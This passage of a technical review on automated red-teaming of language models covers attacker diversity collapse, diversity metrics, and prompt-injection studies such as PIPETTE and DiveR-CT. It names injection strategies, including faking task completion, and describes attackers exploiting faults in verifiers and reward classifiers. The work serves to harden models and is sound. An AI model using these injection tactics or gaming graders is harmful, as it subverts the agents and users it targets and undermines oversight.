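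*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, in which an attacker writes flawed reasoning steps to fool a verifier, uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse. Here, preventing collapse means only that every option keeps some probability above zero. A kind of flaw that the attacker writes once in 485 million attempts meets that condition, yet the verifier would never see an example. For reasoning models, Huang and colleagues prove that under any fixed penalty of this type, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy when the ratio of reward gap to β is large enough.

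### Tracing the narrowing through the loop

Tava confirmed diversity collapse in three runs, then looked for where in the training loop it begins. As before, the target was a chat model and the attacker earned reward only for success.

The study considers six possible causes:

- **Defender adaptation:** the retrained defender blocks some attacks, which leaves the attacker with fewer that work.
- **Success edge:** some attacks work better than others even against a defender that never changes.
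- **Reward reinforcement:** each update makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.
- **Row cap:** an update uses at most 512 attacks, and this selection might favor certain kinds.
- **Update size:** a few very large updates might push the attacker into a narrow range from which it recovers slowly.
- **Measurement:** the diversity score might fall for some other reason, such as longer attacks.

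Three versions of the experiment, or arms, help separate them. The co-trained arm repeated the earlier setup. In the second arm, the defender stayed fixed. In the third, the defender trained as usual but the attacker learned at half the rate. The table gives attack diversity retention, where 1 means the attacks were as varied as the untrained attacker's, and the share of test attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

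| | Co-trained | Fixed defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker narrowed soonest against the fixed defender, so defender adaptation isn't the main cause. Retraining the defender may force some exploration, but here it seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates without preventing it. The half-rate arm's retention looks high after 12 updates mainly because that arm had learned less. When Tava compared the arms at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the half-rate arm's retention was 0.71 to 0.75, lower than the co-trained arm's 0.87 to 0.93, though each range comes from only a few checkpoints.

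The row cap made almost no difference. The attacks for each update were drawn at random, and in the three earlier runs their mix of families differed from that of all eligible attacks by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Large updates can't be the main cause either, because the half-rate arm made only small ones and still lost 30% of its spread. However, an extremely large update near the beginning may have made the fixed-defender arm narrow earlier. The way spread is measured matters more. Attacks grew longer in every arm, and comparing only attacks of similar length raised the half-rate arm's final retention from 0.705 to 0.84, which removes about half of its apparent loss. The other two arms stayed lower on this comparison, at 0.68 and 0.57.

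That leaves the success edge and reward reinforcement, which could work together. To measure the edge, Tava matched each attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks did. The gap was about the same in all three arms, even after the defender had just trained on successful attacks. The training therefore had not improved the defense against attacks similar to earlier successes any more than against other attacks.

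Late in the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks, an advantage the same size as in the worked example. By then the common opening accounted for 83 to 88% of attacks, up from 7 to 16% earlier in the run. This growth is faster than the worked example's exp(0.1) per update.

The advantages also followed the pattern of the example. While the opening was spreading, attacks that used it had a positive average advantage, between +0.07 and +0.28. Once the opening dominated, the average for those attacks was close to zero, and attacks with other openings averaged −0.12 to −0.18.

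### What the study leaves open

Each arm had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences. The co-trained and fixed-defender arms had identical settings for the first two updates, before any defender training, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. The original plan ended at update 12, and Tava extended the runs to update 24 after seeing the results up to that point.

The design doesn't establish a single cause. The experimenter never changed the reward, which would test reinforcement directly, and never measured whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. The reinforcement account predicts that a family overrepresented among the successes will grow in the next batch. The three earlier runs gave this little support, with correlations between overrepresentation and growth close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the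 three new arms, at 0.30 to 0.65.

It is also unknown why some attacks succeed more than others. They may exploit a real weakness in the chat model, or the classifier that scores the answers may be biased toward certain kinds. The attacker may also have become better at the attacks it practiced most. If the classifier is responsible, the attacker has narrowed to attacks that exploit a fault in its own reward, and training the defender on them would fix little.

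### Why unpredictable wording is not enough

An entropy bonus, one of the remedies in the previous section, can raise entropy without producing any new kind of attack, because the total entropy of an attack has two parts:

entropy of the attack = entropy of its family + entropy of its wording within the family.

A bonus for total entropy doesn't distinguish between variety in attack families and variety in wording. If the attacker moves from an 11-to-1 split between two families to an even split, it gains about 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). If it keeps the same family and chooses evenly among ten openings instead of always using one, it gains 2.3. Varying the opening also reduces reward only slightly if all ten work, while using the weaker family more often leads to more failures.

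Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker ended at 1.60 nats per token with the bonus and 1.02 without it, but the added variety was superficial. They attribute this to the reward, which reinforces whatever framing works and doesn't encourage the attacker to try a different one. A different kind of attack earns a positive advantage if the attacker happens to write one and it succeeds, but the algorithm can't reinforce a kind that never appears in the batch.

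Sinha and colleagues changed the reward, though not for attackers. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a learner trained with group relative policy optimization and an entropy bonus settled almost entirely on one region. When they divided each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appeared in the batch, the learner covered all four. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid. The method requires knowing when two outcomes are the same, which is easy for squares on a grid, but for attacks written in ordinary language someone has to decide what counts as the same kind.

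## When do two attacks exploit different weaknesses?

Two attacks exploit different weaknesses if repairing the target against one leaves the other working. Researchers can test this by training the target on one attack and then trying the other, but every test requires a training run. Instead, they usually measure how different the attacks look, by comparing word sequences or embeddings or by counting named strategies. These measures take little compute, but attacks that all exploit one weakness can score as highly varied.

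Two solutions to the library word problem can be worded almost identically yet exploit different weaknesses in the verifier, as when one stops at 126 books and the other misreads the problem and reaches 87. A solution to another problem might give a time in minutes when the question asks for hours. It may share no words with the solution that stops at 126, but both rely on the verifier's failure to check that the final number answers the question.

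### Overlap in wording

BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines it, uses the attacker's earlier attacks as the references, so a lower score means more varied wording.

An attacker can lower this score without changing its approach. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They rewarded some attackers only for success, and others both for success and for writing attacks that scored low on some measure of similarity to each other. In the table, lower similarity means more apparent variety.

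| Added diversity reward | BLEU overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

The attacker rewarded for low BLEU overlap changed letter case and wording. The one rewarded for distant embeddings put an irrelevant question in front of the same kind of injection. Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found that each attacker still relied on one underlying strategy. The language model that judged similarity rated the attacks with irrelevant questions as almost entirely different, so asking a model whether two attacks are alike doesn't settle whether they exploit different weaknesses.

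These attackers had a reason to exploit the measures, because the measures were part of their reward. A measure outside the reward may be more trustworthy, but Tava's count of three-word sequences was outside it and still missed most of the narrowing.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings can match texts that are worded differently. The usual measure built on them is mean pairwise distance, which Tava used. Much of an attack's content is the request itself, so this measure does not separate the attack's subject from its method.

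*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using attacks on 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarity was 0.649 between attacks that used different strategies on the same request, and 0.347 between attacks that used the same strategy on different requests. Across two embedding models and two strategy lists, changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the subject lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker that applies one exploit to many subjects can therefore look more varied than one that tries many exploits on a single subject.

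Tava avoided this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, replaces the goal and the names, addresses and account numbers in each attack with placeholders before embedding it. It uses embedding distance only as a secondary check. Neither method would stop an attacker from adding irrelevant questions.

Even with the subject held fixed, the average distance between attacks is a poor guide to how many kinds there are. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 measures ranked sets of 10,000 items by diversity. The sets differed in how many categories they contained, how evenly the items were spread over them and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance worked fairly well on simulated data, but on Wikipedia sentences its correlation with the true order was about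 half as high, and they advise against using it. This is another reason to treat Tava's attack diversity retention as a rough indicator.

Part of the problem is that the average distance between attacks can rise only slightly once an attacker uses many kinds. If an attacker uses k unrelated kinds of attack equally often, the chance that two random attacks differ in kind is 1 − 1/k. This is also their average distance if we count different kinds as 1 apart and attacks of the same kind as 0 apart. Going from 10 kinds to 50 therefore raises the average only from 0.90 to 0.98.

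### An effective number of attacks

The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns similarities into an effective number of distinct items. For n attacks, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi score is 1 when all the attacks are identical and n when all n are unrelated. If eight attacks are four copies each of two unrelated texts, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both ½ and the score is 2. With seven copies of one text and one of the other, the eigenvalues are 7/8 and 1/8 and the score is 1.46. With 50 equally common, unrelated kinds of attack, the score is 50, so unlike the average distance, it doesn't level off as the number of kinds grows.

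On Su and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's average correlation with the true order was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for graph entropy, the best measure. These results may not hold for attacks several paragraphs long, because the test used single encyclopedia sentences and the ranking of measures partly depended on the embedding model.

The score also depends on the number of attacks, and *AutoPI* warns that scores from different experiments can't be compared. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) proposes keeping only the largest eigenvalues and spreading the sum of the rest evenly among them, to get more stable scores from limited samples.

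No such correction helps if the embedding responds more to the request than to the attack strategy. If every pair in a set of ten attacks had the average similarity that Song and colleagues measured for that kind of pair, ten different strategies applied to one request would have a Vendi score of about 3.7, while one strategy applied to ten requests would score 7.2.

### Counting named strategies

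Another approach is to label each attack from a fixed list of strategies and count the labels. *ASPIRE* (2026), which searches for prompt injections, labels each successful attack by the harm it causes, the method it uses and where the injection is hidden. It summarizes the labels with two numbers. The first is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of attacks in category k. This is the probability that two randomly drawn attacks belong to different categories. The second is entropy divided by its maximum, which equals 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over the whole list.

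If an attacker uses one strategy 97% of the time and three others 1% each, it has used four strategies, but the Gini–Simpson index is only 0.06. If it splits its attacks evenly between two strategies out of ten, the index is 0.50, but the normalized entropy is only 0.30. Larger collections also tend to include more labels by chance, so *AutoPI* compares attackers by the average number of labels in random samples of equal size.

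These corrections assume that the labels divide the attacks usefully. A fixed list leaves out unforeseen strategies, and two of its entries may exploit the same fault. The features that define an archive in quality-diversity search have the same limitations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to counting weaknesses because it sorts attacks by the training failure they exploit, such as safety training that did not generalize as far as the model's other abilities. But this classification still relies on judging how each attack works rather than on the results of repairing a model.

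### What counts as one bug

Software testers have dealt with the same problem when using fuzzers, which feed unusual inputs to a program until it crashes. Thousands of crashes may come from one bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) says that two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes.

The researchers applied this definition to cxxfilt, a small programming tool. They had 57,142 crashing inputs for an old version, and developers had since fixed most of the underlying bugs. The researchers built 812 later versions and recorded which version stopped each crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. A common rule, which treats crashes as different if they pass through different parts of the code, counted more than 57,000 unique crashes. A rule based on the functions active at the time of the crash produced 595 groups, about 16% of which contained more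 than one bug. Superficial rules can therefore both split one bug into many and merge different bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both errors in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

Counting "unique" crashes instead of actual bugs also changed the comparison between fuzzers. One fuzzer found significantly more "unique" crashes than another, but the difference in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant.

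### Testing attacks by repairing the target

Experimenters can apply the same idea to attacks on a trained model by training the target on attack A, then measuring whether attack B still works. In the invented example below, a verifier initially accepts 60% of each of three kinds of wrong solution, and the experimenters then train it only on A.

| Kind of wrong solution | Accepted before training | Accepted after training on A |
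|---|---|---|
| A: stops one step short | 60% | 5% |
| B: gives the answer in the wrong unit | 60% | 8% |
| C: misreads the problem | 60% | 58% |

Training the verifier on attack A removed 92% of A's successes, 87% of B's and 3% of C's. A and B appear to exploit the same weakness, while C exploits a different one. An attacker that produces both A and B looks more diverse than one that produces only A, but adding B covers almost no new weaknesses in this verifier, whereas adding C covers a second one.

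This conclusion requires several checks. The 5% should be measured on new examples of A, since the verifier may have memorized the old ones. The experimenters should also measure false rejections, because a verifier that had become more likely to reject any solution would accept less of B too. In this example, C's success rate barely fell, which is evidence against that explanation. A control run on ordinary data would show whether further training alone lowers B's success rate. With 200 solutions of each kind, chance could produce a difference of up to about 10 points, so C's fall of 2 points is no evidence of a repair.

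A test of whether attacks A and B exploit the same weakness should train the verifier on each attack separately and check whether the other still works, because the two results can differ. Suppose A works only when two faults are present together, while B needs only one of them. Training on B could repair the shared fault and stop A, but training on A might repair only the other fault and leave B working. It would then be too simple to say that A and B exploit the same weakness.

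### What the test costs and what it depends on

Testing ten kinds of attack against each other takes ten training runs, or 30 if each is repeated three times to allow for chance, and produces a table of 100 success rates. Experimenters must also sort the attacks into kinds first. If A were a mixture of two exploits, the success rate of B might fall to 30%, which would be hard to interpret. The fuzzing study had an easier task because developers had already written the fixes and the researchers could check by hand that each one repaired a single bug, whereas retraining a neural network isn't guaranteed to repair only one weakness.

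Whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses depends on the target verifier and how it is trained. A larger model might learn a narrow distinction where a smaller one might reject a whole class of outputs. Longer training might extend a fix to more attacks, or it might only fit the verifier more closely to the attacks it was trained on.

*BASIS* (2026) reports a table of this kind, though for detectors rather than a retrained target. The researchers trained small probes, classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect injections in the input to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one probe on each of six types of injection and tested it on all six. Every probe separated clean from attacked inputs perfectly for every type. By this test, the six types are one kind of attack for that detector. A probe trained on a mixture of all six was better calibrated, with a log-loss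 of 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 for the probes trained on a single type.

Despite this result, the model itself may have more than one weakness. The probe can work by detecting a feature that all injections share, even if the model follows them for different reasons. The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not adapt to the detector. Researchers have built similar transfer tables for reward models.

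Studying the target's internal activity might replace retraining and take less compute. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) and *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) both study the internal mechanisms by which different attacks get past a chat model's safeguards. If two attacks suppress the same internal signal, one repair might stop both, but confirming this would require making the repair.

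### PIPETTE

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures attack strategies through descriptions of how each attack works and rewards the attacker for new strategies. The targets are language-model agents under prompt injection. An agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the surrounding data to finish the user's task, so it can't defend itself well by refusing everything.

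He and colleagues began by comparing two existing attackers trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer comes from Wen and colleagues, and PISmith adds a bonus for unpredictable wording and shrinks that bonus once attacks begin to succeed. Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 combinations of a user task and an injected task. The researchers saved every successful injection and used them to train the attacked agent.

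PISmith was the stronger attacker. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, it succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training cases, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and it collected more injections. But after reinforcement learning on these collections, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable, with a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

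This worst case is the highest success rate among three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject uses prewritten injections that imitate a chat system's formatting. TAP and a genetic search use a language model to rewrite the injection up to about 250 times per case. He et al. suspected that PISmith had applied a few strategies to more tasks, and that the extra successes therefore taught the agent little.

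### From injections to a dictionary of strategies

To test this, He and colleagues had a small language model describe the strategies in each successful injection. For each strategy, the model recorded a short name, the passage that carries it out and an explanation of how it redirects the agent. The explanation leaves out the particular task, so an attack's subject is much less likely to be confused with its method.

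An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. Many explanations describe the same strategy in different words, and some describe a mixture, so He and colleagues compress them into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. If the explanation vectors are the columns of X, they find a dictionary D and a table of coefficients Γ that minimize

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ|Γₖⱼ|,

where each column of D has length at most 1. The first term penalizes explanations that the dictionary reproduces badly. The other pushes most coefficients to zero, so that each explanation uses only a few basic strategies. A language model then names each column from the records that contribute most to it, and near-duplicates are merged. In one strategy the injection pretends that the current task is finished, and in another it presents the injected task as an item in the agent's own workflow.

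To score a new injection, the system finds a sparse combination of dictionary columns that reproduces the injection's explanation and passes the five largest contributors to a 14-billion-parameter grader. The grader splits the new strategy into parts, weights critical parts 2 and other parts 1, and calculates how much of the total weight the known strategies cover. It converts this share to a rating from 1 to 5 and subtracts a point if a critical part is missing, with a minimum rating of 1.

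For example, a strategy might have two critical parts and one minor part. If only the minor part is new, the coverage is 4/5, which gives a rating of 3. If only one critical part is new, the coverage is 3/5, which gives a rating of 2, and the deduction lowers it to 1. The system rescales each rating to between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings of all the strategies in the injection to get a coverage score. A score of 1 means the dictionary fully explains the attack, and 0 means the attack is new.

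This score supported the suspicion that the attackers had narrowed. He and colleagues rebuilt each attacker's dictionary every 25 steps from all its successes so far and measured how well it explained the ChatInject attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score leveled off at about 0.20 with the Qwen agent and 0.35 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first 50 steps.

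### Rewarding uncovered strategies

The same score provides a reward for a new attacker, called PIPETTE-Red:

coverage reward = success × (1 − coverage score),

where success is 1 or 0. An original attack that fails therefore earns nothing for its originality. The attacker also receives the ordinary reward for success and a small one for correct format. The algorithm compares each reward separately across six attempts at the same case and then adds up the results, with weights of 1 for success, 0.25 for format and 0.5 for coverage.

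Rewarding coverage matters when every attempt succeeds, because the attacker then learns nothing from a reward for success alone. If five attempts repeat known strategies and one uses a new strategy, the new one gets a coverage advantage of about +2.24 and the others about −0.45, before weighting. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the same values whether the new attack is entirely or only slightly original, so a grading error on a single attempt could have as much influence as a real discovery.

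Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary from the earlier records and any new ones with a coverage score below 0.5. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely, and if the system discarded old records, the attacker could return to old strategies.

PIPETTE-Red's dictionaries eventually explained the ChatInject attacks much better, scoring about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. This is evidence of broader coverage, but it rests on one family of unseen attacks and on a grader that He and colleagues did not check against human labels. PIPETTE-Red had also trained on that grader's scores, though not on ChatInject attacks.

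### Did broader coverage harden the agents?

He and colleagues trained agents on all three collections in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to take the same actions with an injection present as it had taken on clean data. The last two columns show worst-case attack success, where lower is better.

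| Agent and attacker | Training cases broken | Injections collected | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
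| Llama, PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE-Red's collection produced the most robust agent in all four settings. The ranking of the two older attackers reversed when the Qwen agent was trained by supervised fine-tuning, with PISmith's attacks giving slightly better protection than RL-Hammer's. The training method also mattered more than the choice between those two attackers. On PISmith's collection, the Qwen agent's worst case was 47.5% with one method and 12.5% with the other, so the result of a test for shared weaknesses could depend on how experimenters retrain the target.

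Each rate comes from only 40 test cases, so one case changes a rate by 2.5 points. The reversal and the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer on Llama after reinforcement learning are each a single case. The 20-point gap on Qwen is eight cases. He and colleagues also chose test cases on which simple attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen agent, so the rates describe a stress test, not typical use.

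The collections differ in size, which complicates the comparison. PIPETTE-Red gave the Qwen agent almost twice as many injections as RL-Hammer did, and 16% more than PISmith. This could explain some of PIPETTE-Red's advantage, though size can't explain why PISmith's collection did worse after reinforcement learning than RL-Hammer's smaller one. PIPETTE-Red also worked on 12 training cases per step, while the others worked on four. Over 250 steps it made 3,000 visits to training cases instead of 1,000, so it had more chances to break each case and probably spread its injections over more tasks. A cleaner comparison would train PIPETTE-Red with and without the coverage reward, then draw equally large samples from both collections, matched by task.

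He and colleagues therefore don't claim that narrow strategies are the only cause of the difference. They also didn't train an agent on one strategy from the dictionary and test it on another. Pretending that a task is finished and posing as a workflow item are different strategies, but both may exploit the same failure to distinguish data from instructions. The dictionary improves on comparing whole texts, but it still describes the attacks rather than the agent's faults.

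### The complete defense

PIPETTE also includes PIPETTE-Blue, a method for training the defending agent. The agent first learns to check whether the data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for these checks and for the final outcome, with an extra signal for each token. The system computes this signal by comparing the token's probability when the agent is told to ignore the injection with its probability when the agent is told to obey it.

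The Qwen agent trained this way completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86% before any hardening. Ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks lowered completion to 59.79% and 58.76%, respectively. The clean-task completion rate serves the same purpose for agents as the false rejection rate does for verifiers, and its increase here suggests that the agent was not simply avoiding anything suspicious.

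He and colleagues tested the full system against the two searches on three models. After training, the genetic search's success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama, from 70% to 5% on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 92.5% to 10% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The share of user tasks the Qwen model completed under that attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%. The system combines varied attacks with a better training method, so these results don't show how much the variety contributed. The search used a 4-billion-parameter attacker with at most 248 attempts per case, and He and colleagues note that a larger budget might succeed more often. They ran only one round and did not train a new attacker against the hardened agents.

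## Can rewards for novelty keep one attacker exploring?

A reward for novelty makes a single attacker's attacks more varied, but the attacker can often earn it by changing the wording or subject of an exploit it already uses. Two other approaches have done better in direct comparisons. One trains the attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, instead of only those with the highest reward. The other retrains the target during the search, so that old exploits stop working. The attackers in all of these studies targeted chat models or agents, not verifiers of reasoning, and several studies measured only how varied the attacks were, not whether training on them made the target harder to fool.

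### A reward for attacks unlike earlier ones

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model to write an attack x that draws a toxic reply y from a target. Training maximizes the average of

R(y) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

R(y) is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply is. The β term is the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, and the λ₀ term is an entropy bonus. The last two terms are the novelty rewards. B₁ falls as x shares more short word sequences with all the attacks written so far in training, and B₂ falls as the embedding of x gets closer to theirs. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

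Because the novelty reward depends on past attacks, it falls as an attacker repeats the same ten known exploits, while the attacker's entropy stays the same if it picks among them at random. Hong and colleagues tested this on a task where the attacker adds a few words to a movie review and GPT-2 continues the text. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised variety in embeddings and left variety in wording unchanged. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also fell well short of the full reward. So did an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's replies, because an attacker can keep using familiar attacks as long as the replies differ.

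The added variety didn't reduce the success rate. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, the attacker with the novelty reward drew toxic replies more often than the other attackers. It also found 196 attacks that worked on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. However, the examples Hong and colleagues print are harmless questions that drew odd, dismissive replies, such as one telling the user that becoming a doctor was not a realistic option. Some of the 196 may therefore reflect faults in the classifier as much as in the chat model. The study didn't train a target model on the attacks.

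### A memory that goes stale

Measuring an attack's novelty by its average similarity to the whole history works less well as the history grows. Suppose an attacker has written 1,000 attacks and then finds one that resembles none of them. After it has written ten copies of the new attack, the next copy's average similarity to the history is 10/1,010, or about 0.01, so it still counts as almost entirely new. After 100 copies, the average is still only 0.09.

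Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *DiveR-CT* and compared each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbors in the history. In the example, the average similarity would reach 0.63 after ten copies and 1 after 16, which would leave no novelty to reward.

They also made success a constraint in the objective. Their attacker maximizes novelty while keeping the average score for unsafe replies above a chosen threshold. The weight on success rises automatically when the average is below the threshold and drops when it is above. The attacker therefore gains little by turning an attack that already works into a slightly more toxic one.

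At a success rate of about 87%, these changes raised a score for variety in wording from 0.57, under Hong and colleagues' method, to 0.75. Average distance between embeddings rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. An attacker without any novelty reward scored 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. The nearest-neighbor comparison accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues went back to the full history but kept the constraint, the other measures of variety fell, while average distance between embeddings rose slightly because the attacker was again rewarded for increasing it.

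This study also measured whether the target became harder to attack. The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 chat model to refuse the successful attacks from each method, mixing in twice as many ordinary instructions. On three outside collections of harmful prompts, the models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on attacks from Hong and colleagues' method, then those trained on attacks rewarded only for success. The ranking supports the case for variety, although a chat model this small and weakly protected is easy to improve.

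### Paying for novelty only when the attack works

Adding a novelty score to the success score lets the attacker earn reward for attacks that fail. Suppose success is worth 1 and novelty up to 1. An original attack that fails might earn 0.9, almost as much as the 1.05 for a successful attack that nearly copies earlier ones. Against a well-defended target, original failures are a more dependable source of reward than successes. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0 for the original failure, 0.05 for the successful near-copy and 0.9 for an equally original success.

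The problem occurs in practice. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues switched to better-protected Llama chat models, the success rate of Hong and colleagues' method dropped sharply at its default weights. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues multiply their strategy-coverage reward by success. For a sneaky prover, the equivalent rule would reward novelty only when the solution is wrong and the verifier accepts it.

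A study from OpenAI by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies all the parts of the reward:

R = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity.

Before training, a language model produces thousands of goals for the attacker. Each goal comes with an example attack and a criterion for judging whether the target's reply achieves the goal. The success term is a grader's estimated probability that the reply meets the criterion. For harmful requests, the researchers average this probability with a moderation classifier's score.

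The attacker then writes several attacks in a row on the same goal and sees its earlier attempts each time. The first attack gets a higher reward if it stays close to the example. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, this keeps the attacker from starting every attack the same way. Each later attack is scored for novelty, which is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. The brevity term discourages attackers from raising their novelty by adding arbitrary text.

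To reward new methods rather than new subjects, one version removes the part of the embedding that reflects the goal:

φ′(x) = φ(x) − Pφ(x),

where φ(x) is the attack's embedding and P projects it onto the directions spanned by the example attacks in the batch. Novelty then depends only on φ′, which is meant to capture style and tactics.

The table gives the results for harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. The trained attackers are about the size of GPT-3.5.

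| Attacker | Embedding distance | Distance with goals removed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted but untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Success plus novelty, as in Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals and examples, no novelty | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, examples and novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with goals removed from novelty | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

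The generated goals and examples accounted for much of the improvement, since they beat the older novelty reward without the multi-step novelty term. The older method's success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over three runs.

However, the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals. Replies to the two multi-step attackers met the specific criterion only 3% of the time, because satisfying the moderation classifier was easier. The attackers' memory also covered only one goal at a time, so an attacker could earn the full novelty reward by using the same ten tactics on every goal. Beutel and colleagues measured only the variety and success of the attacks and did not train a target on them.

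### Novelty earned by rewording

Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from Hong and colleagues' method looked diverse according to their measures but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". Wen and colleagues later found the same problem in prompt injection. Removing the goal from the embedding solves this only partly at best, because a change of tone also changes the rest of the embedding.

A more recent comparison, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), gave mixed results. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both attacker and target, adding a diversity term to training made the attacker slightly less successful on the kinds of task used in training, but more successful on other kinds, and its successful attacks were more varied. When the researchers added the same term to their best setup, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the target,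 training collapsed, and they could not explain why. The comparison measured the attacks but did not measure how a retrained target performed.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network is a model trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If one attack earns twice the reward of another, the model should write it twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty would favor the better attack until the other disappeared.

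Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, define the reward of an attack as

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ).

T(x) is a classifier's probability that the target's reply is harmful, combined over several replies as a geometric mean. The base model's probability of writing the attack, π₀(x), serves as a measure of how natural it is. β and γ are temperatures that set how strongly each factor counts. The attacker learns by minimizing

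(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. This loss is zero for every attack only when π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired distribution.

Unlike the usual rewards, this loss lowers the probability of a successful attack if the attacker writes it more often than the attack's share of the total reward warrants.

The temperature β controls how much variety remains, much as the penalty weight does in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose two attacks are equally natural, with T = 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The attacker should write the better one 1.5 times as often at β = 1 and about 58 times as often at β = 0.1. A flow network with a low temperature is therefore as narrow as an attacker that maximizes reward, while one with a high temperature writes many natural-sounding attacks that fail.

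The ideal distribution has the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model, but the training differs in practice. The flow-network loss works on attacks from any source, so Lee and colleagues also train on a replay buffer (a store of earlier attacks) and on samples drawn at other temperatures. A kind of attack that the attacker has almost stopped writing can therefore still appear in a batch and be reinforced.

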